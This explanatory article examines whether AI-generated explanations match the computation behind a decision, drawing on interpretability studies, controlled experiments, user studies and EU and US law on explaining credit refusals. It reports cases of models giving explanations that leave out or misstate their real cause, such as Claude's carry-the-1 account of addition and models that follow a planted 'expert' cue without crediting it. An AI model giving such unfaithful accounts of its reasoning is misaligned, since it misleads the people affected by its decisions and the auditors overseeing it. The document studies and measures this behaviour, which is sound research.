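The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". The researchers regard changes in the output as the most important evidence, because some effects on intermediate features follow automatically from the way they intervene.

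### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same method revealed a false explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. The graph showed two parallel paths. One used approximate sizes, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits, through a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

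When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but its circuits for adding developed through a different process during training, so its explanations didn't have to match how it adds.

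Claude's explanation was partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. The evidence for that step is fairly strong, because the same feature also adds last digits in other contexts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped Claude predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

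The evidence that Claude did not carry the 1 is weaker. A graph can miss part of a computation, and the researchers stress that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from those. An attribution graph of a refused loan might therefore show that debts contributed to the refusal, but religion could still have played a part even if it did not appear in the graph.

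### Comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on

A cheaper check ignores the features and compares which parts of the input the answer and the explanation depend on. Parcalabescu and Frank introduced a measure of this kind, CC-SHAP, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2024). It applies SHAP to the words of the prompt twice, once to find how much each word contributed to the answer, and once to find how much it contributed to the explanation, averaged over the explanation's tokens. With $a$ and $e$ for the resulting lists of scores, the measure is their cosine similarity:

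$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot e}{\|a\|\,\|e\|} .$$

It is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Here is an invented example for a refused loan:

| Part of the application | Contribution to the refusal | Contribution to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Income | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Religion | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The similarity is $0.24/(0.678 \cdot 0.762) \approx 0.46$. The refusal depended mostly on the sentence about religion, but the letter did not depend on it at all, so an auditor would have good reason to investigate further.

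A high score would not prove that the letter is true. If the letter included "your religion played no part in our decision", the model would have to use the sentence about religion in its input to write that. The two lists might then agree well, even though the letter is false. Two processes can also depend on the same inputs and do different things with them. Claude's answer to 36 + 59 and its account of carrying the 1 presumably both depended on the numbers 36 and 59, so CC-SHAP could give that explanation a high score. Parcalabescu and Frank describe their measure as one of self-consistency, and argue that many supposed tests of faithfulness also measure self-consistency.

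A low score can mislead too, because an explanation depends on its own earlier words as well as on the prompt. Suppose the word "refused" near the end of a letter gets 0.2 of its influence directly from the debt figures in the application and 0.8 from the phrase "too high" earlier in the letter. If "too high" gets 0.9 of its influence from the debt figures, their total influence on "refused" is $0.2 + 0.8 \cdot 0.9 = 0.92$. A method that counts only direct influence from the prompt would give a score of only 0.2.

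Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add up these indirect contributions. Their graphs connect words in the text, unlike the graphs of internal features that traced Claude's addition. Including indirect contributions improved the attributions by up to 40% on average on their measures, across several models and datasets. But the method assumes that influence adds up linearly, and it discards negative influence, such as a steady job making a refusal less likely.

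### A known cause that explanations leave out

None of these methods shows whether a model uses the cause of its decision when it writes the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested this with a planted cue. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. The models also answered every question without the cue. In a separate turn, they had to explain why they had chosen X. The experiment fixed the answer at X so that later interventions could change only the explanation.

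In three models, the cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline of about 22%. Yet in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations credited the expert. A person read every mention that the automatic detector found, and a wider search found only eight mentions that the detector had missed among 8,464 explanations.

The omissions alone don't show how the models produced the explanations. A model might make up an explanation that fits the answer without using the expert's opinion. Or the opinion might influence the explanation, perhaps by making it more confident, without being mentioned. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher has to look at the computation that produces the explanation.

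Interpretability researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a network uses a piece of information: they read the information from an activation, trace an effect to a few components, or change the output by altering an activation. Eftekharizadeh argues that none of these is sufficient. All three can be present even if the content of the information makes no difference to the explanation. Each therefore needs its own control, which removes the specific information (in this case, which option the expert named) and keeps as much else as possible the same.

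**Tracing an effect to a few components.** Some parts of a network help write any fluent text, so they will look important for an explanation even if they don't carry the cue. To control for this, the selected components are compared with a random set of the same kind from the same layers. In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random components did. For the explanation, the ratio was 1.85, below the test's minimum of 2.0, and the effect was also too small relative to its variation.

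**Moving activations into the explanation.** Patching activations from the decision into the explanation may change the explanation just because they are out of place there. The control patches in activations from a run in which the expert named a different option. If the explanation uses the expert's choice, the two patches should have different effects. The patches moved the explanation measure by 0.194 and 0.189. When a further comparison also matched prompt length, the difference was −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting a foreign activation, although the interval is also consistent with a small effect of the expert's choice.

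The prompt states the expert's choice, which serves as the cue, so the model's activations should contain it. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in activation space to the differences between options. On questions left out of the fitting, these directions accounted for 94 to 97% of the variation from changing the cue. Eftekharizadeh then altered the activation along these directions and measured the effect on the probabilities for the explanation's first token. One control used a random direction typical of the model's activations. A stricter control repeated the fitting procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named.

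### Subtracting the effect of scrambled labels

The logic of the last control is a subtraction. If $\Delta_{\text{cue}}$ is the effect of the fitted direction and $\Delta_{\text{control}}$ the effect of the control direction, then

$$\text{specific effect} = \Delta_{\text{cue}} - \Delta_{\text{control}} .$$

Suppose an auditor fits a direction for religion in the loan model, removes it from an activation, and measures how much the letter changes. On this scale, 1 is the change from actually rewriting the sentence about religion in the application. The numbers are invented:

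| Direction removed | Effect on the letter | What remains for religion |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.30 | |
| Random direction | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The direction fitted to scrambled labels contains no information about who belongs to which religion, yet it produces $0.21/0.30 = 70\%$ of the religion direction's effect. Most of that effect must therefore come from something else that the fitting procedure picks up, such as a direction that strongly affects all kinds of text. Comparing the religion direction only with a random direction would not reveal this problem. Eftekharizadeh accepts a result only if the scrambled-label direction produces less than 50% of the effect, even at the upper end of the confidence interval for that share.

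The strongest real result, from Llama-3.2-3B, followed the same pattern. The cue direction had a clearly larger effect than the random one in all three repetitions, but the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. An auditor who had used only the random direction would have accepted the result. The scrambled control is imperfect because scrambling also changes how often each pair of options occurs in the data. The cue direction's effect was also tiny, at 0.28% of the change from replacing the cue itself.

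The four models gave different results:

| Model | Increase in the cued wrong answer | Explanations crediting the expert | Effect of the cue direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% | None detected |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% | Mostly reproduced by scrambled labels |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% | About 0.01% of a real change of cue, and not specific |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | At most 1.8% | Passed one of two tests |

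### The result that passed

The experiment either erased the cue direction from the activation or replaced its value with the value for a different cue. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction had no clear effect. Replacing its value had only about 0.05% of the effect of actually changing the cue, but this was larger than the effect of either control in all three repetitions. The result passed under the rules Eftekharizadeh had set in advance.

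However, replacing the cue's value changed the activation about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one. In the loan example, suppose the religion edit has size 3 and effect 0.30, and the scrambled edit has size 1 and effect 0.10. Subtracting the scrambled edit's effect leaves 0.20 for religion, but both edits have an effect of 0.10 per unit, so the size of the edit could explain the whole difference. Using a direction of length 1 doesn't prevent this, because the size of the edit also depends on how far the activation already extends in that direction.

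The cue created another ambiguity. The model still had to explain answer X, so changing the expert's choice from X to Y also made the expert disagree with that answer. The effect might come from this disagreement rather than from the particular option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass along with both problems and leaves the rules unchanged.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B are also a good reason to test on fresh data. On an earlier set of questions, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018, and the confidence interval excluded zero. On the final test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

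### Why a failed control means "not established"

Despite these failures, the models may still have used the cue when they explained themselves. The main experiment edited the activation at one position in one layer, and only along straight directions. The model could have used the cue in a different layer, in a form that no single direction captures, or through several positions at once. The cue also stayed in the prompt, so the model could have read it there while writing the explanation, bypassing the edited activation.

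The choice of layer made a negative result more likely. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read (layer 3 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 2 in Llama-3.2-3B). Information from the prompt is usually easiest to read in early layers, before the network has done much with it. Choosing the layer with the largest effect would have risked a false positive, because among enough layers one will usually seem to work by chance. A failed control therefore supports only the verdict "not established" for the route tested.

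The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters, and they had to explain X even on questions where the cue had not led them to answer X. Larger models might reuse more of a decision when they explain it. But the controls apply to models of any size, and without them a positive result in any of the four would have been hard to interpret.

### Explanations of random networks

An even simpler control is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. In a similar test in 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analyzed the scans with common methods of the time. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It had tested so many regions that some matched by chance, and it had not corrected for this.

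Méloux and colleagues report similar results for interpretability methods. They ran BERT on 1,000 film reviews and trained a probe on each layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then randomized BERT's weights 100 times and trained new probes on each copy. At every layer, the probes on the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. The probes' accuracy is therefore not good evidence that BERT works out the sentiment of a text. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can probably learn by itself that "terrible" goes with negative reviews.

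They turn this comparison into a general test. For any method that gives an explanation a score, run it on the real network and on $B$ randomized copies, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{randomized copies that score at least as well}\}}{B+1} .$$

If the real network scores better than all 20 copies, $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048. The copies need no training, and some versions of the test need even less computation, such as those that randomize only one block of the network or randomly rotate its activations.

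A method can pass this test, and the margin by which it passes is often informative. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe could partly predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name before any layer had processed it, with an $R^2$ of about 0.45. After random layers had processed the name, the $R^2$ fell to about 0.38. The probe did better with the trained layers than with the random ones, so training had added some knowledge of geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

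For a loan model, a successful test would show that a representation of, say, the debt-to-income ratio comes from training. The model might still not use that representation to refuse the loan, so this control can't replace the others.

### When several explanations fit

Even if an explanation passes every control, other explanations may fit the network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

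The researchers separately ran each of the network's possible circuits, which are subsets of its neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that behaved like the steps of each. This gave 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. More than one explanation remained even when they kept only the simplest.

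The number of explanations rose quickly with the size of the network, and no network in the main experiments had only one circuit interpretation. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn very many tasks, so the problem could be less severe for them, but nobody can list all their circuits to check. Some philosophers would also accept several explanations as long as each one makes correct predictions.

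Tests of a model can support rival explanations of the same decision. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, adapted here to loans, a model contains two units, A and B. Both switch on when an applicant's debts are high, and the model refuses the loan if either is on. If an auditor switches off only B, the model still makes every decision correctly, which suggests that only A matters. Switching off only A suggests just as strongly that only B matters. The two units play identical roles, so the auditor can't choose between these explanations by picking the simpler one.

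Switching units on instead resolves the question. For an applicant with low debts, both units are normally off, and the explanations make different predictions:

| Intervention | Model's decision | If only A mattered | If only B mattered | If either were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch A on | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Switch B on | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the last explanation is right both times. In a real network, it is much harder to know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible explanations.

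Suppose part A of the model responds to debts, part B responds to a postcode with many defaults, and both are active for a loan applicant. A letter that cites only the debts gives a real and sufficient reason for the refusal. But if the applicant pays off the debts and applies again, the model will still refuse them because of their postcode.

### Checking one explanation, step by step

Suppose the letter says, "We refused your loan because your debts are 41% of your income, above our limit of 40%." An auditor with full access to the model could check it as follows:

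1. **Turn the letter into predictions.** Lowering the debts to 39% of income should lead to an approval, and changing the applicant's religion or postcode should make no difference. Write these down before running anything.

2. **Change the application and run the model again.** Repeat each version several times, since the model can answer the same prompt differently. If the predictions fail, the letter is wrong or incomplete, and there is no need to look inside the model to know it. If they hold, the letter predicts the decision, but the model may still reach it in a different way.

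3. **Fix the rules for the internal tests.** Use one set of applications to decide which layers to examine, how to measure an effect and how large it has to be. Keep another set for the final test, and use it only once.

4. **Look for the stated reason inside the model.** An attribution graph of the refusal can suggest which features for debts and income contributed, and whether features for religion or postcode did too. A probe can show whether an activation contains the ratio. Run the same method on randomized copies of the model, and treat anything that survives as a hypothesis.

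5. **Intervene on the decision.** Replace the representation of the debt ratio with one from an otherwise similar applicant at 39%, and check whether the model now approves the loan. Do the same for religion and postcode, which the letter implies should have no effect.

6. **Subtract the controls.** Repeat each intervention with a direction fitted to scrambled labels and with a random direction. Measure how much each edit actually changed the activation, and compare only edits of similar size.

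7. **Look for a second route.** Switch the suspected components on as well as off, separately and together. If two explanations still fit, report both.

8. **Test the writing of the letter separately.** To find out whether the model drew on the real cause when it explained itself, hold the refusal fixed and repeat the interventions and controls while the model writes the letter. A letter can pass the earlier steps and fail this one if the model guessed the right reason.

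9. **Give a verdict on each claim.** "Your debts contributed", "the limit is 40%" and the implied "nothing else mattered" are separate claims. Mark each one as supported, contradicted or not established, and state which layers, positions and edit sizes the tests covered. The claim that nothing else mattered will usually remain "not established", because the tests can only rule out the causes and routes that the auditor thought to examine.

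## Do generated explanations help people, and do they meet legal duties to explain?

A refused applicant can't run any of these checks and has to decide from the letter alone whether to accept the refusal, pay off a debt or challenge the bank. Readers can like a letter without understanding the model any better, and better understanding doesn't always lead to better decisions. In the XAIstories surveys, prose helped people understand a credit model, but their own credit decisions matched the model's no more often than before.

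### Guessing what the model will answer

Hong and Roth gave people the prediction task in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 student volunteers a yes/no question and the answer from a "robot", which was GPT-4, then asked them to guess its answer to a follow-up question. In one trial, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. The volunteers had to guess whether it would still answer no if someone altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins.

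In a second phase, the volunteers could also read GPT-4's explanation. The explanation for the Oscars could support either guess, because it cited both their shape, which the follow-up question had already dealt with, and the damage they would suffer.

The share of correct guesses rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, or roughly 15 more correct guesses out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The phase with explanations came second, so practice may account for part of the small gain in accuracy.

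The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion people could apply directly to the follow-up question. But some volunteers switched from a right guess to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

Language models that did the same task seemed to benefit far more. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 by about 15 percentage points on average, and that of the weaker GPT-3.5 by about 31. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people always had to choose. This matters a great deal, as GPT-4.1's results on one set of questions show:

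| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it guessed | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct when it guessed | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Correct overall | 66.0% | 80.9% |

If GPT-4.1 had been no more accurate when it guessed, its overall score would still have risen to $0.919 \cdot 0.860 = 79.0\%$. So 13 of the 15 points gained came from guessing more often.

The models were also poor stand-ins for people. On questions both answered, their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would match half the time. Mayne and colleagues measured clear gains from self-explanations, but their predictors were language models, so the gains may not carry over to human readers.

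### Which explanations people prefer

People may also prefer an explanation that gets the facts wrong. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, took 20 exchanges in which users had asked a system about a loan decision or a diabetes risk score. The system had answered from fixed templates. The researchers had a GPT model write a second answer from the same information, and 9 experts and 11 laypeople rated both versions from 1 to 5:

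| | Experts, template | Experts, GPT | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP answers only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts and laypeople both found GPT's answers more useful and preferred them overall, but experts rated them as less correct, especially when the answers explained SHAP values. Laypeople did not rate correctness significantly differently, and they still preferred GPT's SHAP answers.

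The SHAP errors occurred when GPT interpreted the bars in the system's charts in the usual way and so reversed a feature's influence. In these charts, positive bars always pointed toward the good outcome, such as an approved loan, and the prompt had explained this.

The study is small, with only five SHAP answers, and a technical fault kept some participants from seeing the SHAP charts. Raters agreed very little about correctness, even among the experts. The templates were stiff and technical, so a well-written template might have narrowed the gap in usefulness. But the result for SHAP is large, and it is consistent with the sign errors narrators made in other experiments.

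### Accepting right and wrong answers

People who can't spot a false explanation may still do well if they know when to reject the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. They answered hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

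The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People shown only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. People also rated the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones, at 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale.

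Whether such explanations improve decisions depends on how often the model is right. If Theta is right with probability $p$, the figures in the table imply that an explanation changes the reader's accuracy by

$$11.0\,p - 4.6\,(1-p)$$

percentage points. This is positive whenever $p$ is above about 0.29, so people would benefit on average from being persuaded by any reasonably accurate model. The exact threshold applies only to these questions. The benefit also comes mostly from trusting the model more, which a simple instruction to trust it might achieve as well, and people would still accept more of its errors.

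Sources, by contrast, made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although people clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the tasks. All the links led to real, relevant pages, so the result may not hold when a model's sources are made up.

Contradictions also seemed to help people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people were less likely to accept those answers. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. But there were only three such explanations, and the contradictions were not planned.

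Kim and colleagues define an explanation as support for an answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer. A person who doubts Theta's claim about Brazil can look up the population, but a loan applicant who doubts that debts caused the refusal has no similar way to check. The letter can also give the wrong cause without containing a contradiction.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

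Length alone can make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. In one experiment, some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

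Short explanations made people more confident than bare statements did, and long ones made them more confident still. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{confidence in a right answer} > \text{confidence in a wrong answer}).$$

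Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and a statistical test moderately favored no real difference between the two. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored much higher, between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60.

One remedy is to make the wording match the model's confidence. To estimate the effect, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials where the two already matched, such as those where an uncertain model had written "I am not sure". In those trials, people judged the answers' reliability considerably more accurately.

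The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. They could better tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but they usually didn't know the right answer themselves. A loan officer with access to the applicant's file might be able to make better use of such a warning. An applicant probably could not, and even an accurate statement of the model's confidence would not explain why it had refused the loan.

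### What EU data protection law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a legal right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice set out what this information must include.

In that case, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. But according to that information, her credit was very good, which could hardly explain the refusal.

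The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, so that she can contest the decision. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so the company can't simply send her a formula or a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complex.

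Checking the explanation is harder. The Austrian court warned that the right would be meaningless if companies could send people incorrect information. Its expert proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose the formula, the values it assigned to the woman, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could compare them. The Court of Justice did not require all of this. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

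A bank that sends generated letters should therefore be able to show an authority what each letter is based on. If a narrator wrote the letter from a SHAP table, the bank has the table and can compare the letter with it, but that may not be enough. A table cut down to four features leaves out other data that the model used. To describe the effect of different data, as the Court suggested, the bank has to run the model again. If the narrator added a reason, such as "a low income signals risk", the bank can't show that the model applied that principle.

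A self-explanation gives the bank even less to show. A letter written by the model could satisfy the ruling if it correctly described the decision. But if a sentence about religion changed the decision and the letter cites only debts, the letter doesn't describe how the model actually decided. It could also conceal a second violation, because the GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions based on sensitive data such as religion. The Austrian woman could see that her explanation didn't fit the refusal, but an applicant with real debts would have no such clue that the letter left something out.

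The ruling doesn't say how closely a "principle" has to match the model's computation. For example, a model might only copy memorized decisions that were based on a debt limit, while the letter cites the limit itself. Since the Court doesn't want a description of every step, it would probably accept a true account of the data and criteria that leaves out the model's internal features. Judges don't have to settle this question in the more common case, where the letter gives the wrong criterion.

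### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever uses the system must explain its role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

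It is not entirely clear when this right starts to apply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk systems, including those used for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the postponed duties as those in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. Article 86 therefore appears to apply already. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that it does not have to provide this explanation until December 2027.

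Unlike the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes with the help of an AI system. Suppose the bank's model estimates a 57% risk of default, and a loan officer reads the file and refuses the loan. A narrated SHAP table explains the 57%, but not how much weight the officer gave it, what limit the bank applies, or what else in the file mattered. A language model could include all of this in a letter only if the bank recorded it. If the model has only the file and the refusal, it would have to guess the officer's reasons, as it may also do when explaining its own decisions.

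### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law focuses more narrowly on the reasons themselves. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't merely write that the applicant failed to reach a required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the rule also requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

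A short list taken from a correct attribution fits this duty fairly well. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it doesn't need the part of a narrative that is hardest to check. A narrator could make a compliant list worse by presenting a favorable factor, such as income, as a reason for the refusal.

A self-explanation can look specific without giving the model's actual reason. If a denial letter said "Your debts are too high for your income", a lender that compared it only with the application would find nothing wrong. The lender would have to test the model to know whether debts were a principal reason. A vaguer phrase, such as "a combination of financial factors", wouldn't solve the problem because it isn't specific enough.

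### Prose that people can use and prose that a bank can verify

There is a good case for simple prose. The Court of Justice rejected raw formulas because people can't use them, and readers in the dialogue study found technically correct templates much less useful than GPT's answers. A sentence such as "With debts of 39% of your income instead of 41%, we would have approved the loan" might help applicants decide what to do next, while even a perfectly faithful map of the loan model's features would help almost none of them.

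Besides sometimes being wrong, unverified explanations may discourage people from asking questions. Kim and colleagues also asked people whether they had a follow-up question for Theta. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65.3% did, compared with 27.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. If applicants react to letters in the same way, a convincing but false letter would make them less likely to ask the bank questions, although EU law gives them an explanation so that they can contest the decision. The bank would also receive fewer complaints, which it might take as a sign that its letters were good.

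These aims conflict less if the language model only writes the letter and the bank decides what the letter may claim. The sentence about debts of 39% is easy to read, and the bank can test it by running its lending model once more. But the sentence can be true and still incomplete, because changing the postcode might also have led to an approval. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know that. The letter should therefore list the other data that affected the decision, even if this makes it longer and less satisfying.

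The bank should do this testing before it sends the letter, because most people in the experiment didn't click on links that would have taken seconds to check, and an applicant can't rerun the bank's model. The bank could offer a tool that lets applicants change their figures and see the new decision, much as Theta's sources let people check its answers. The tool would help applicants who used it, but the rest would still depend on the letter being right.
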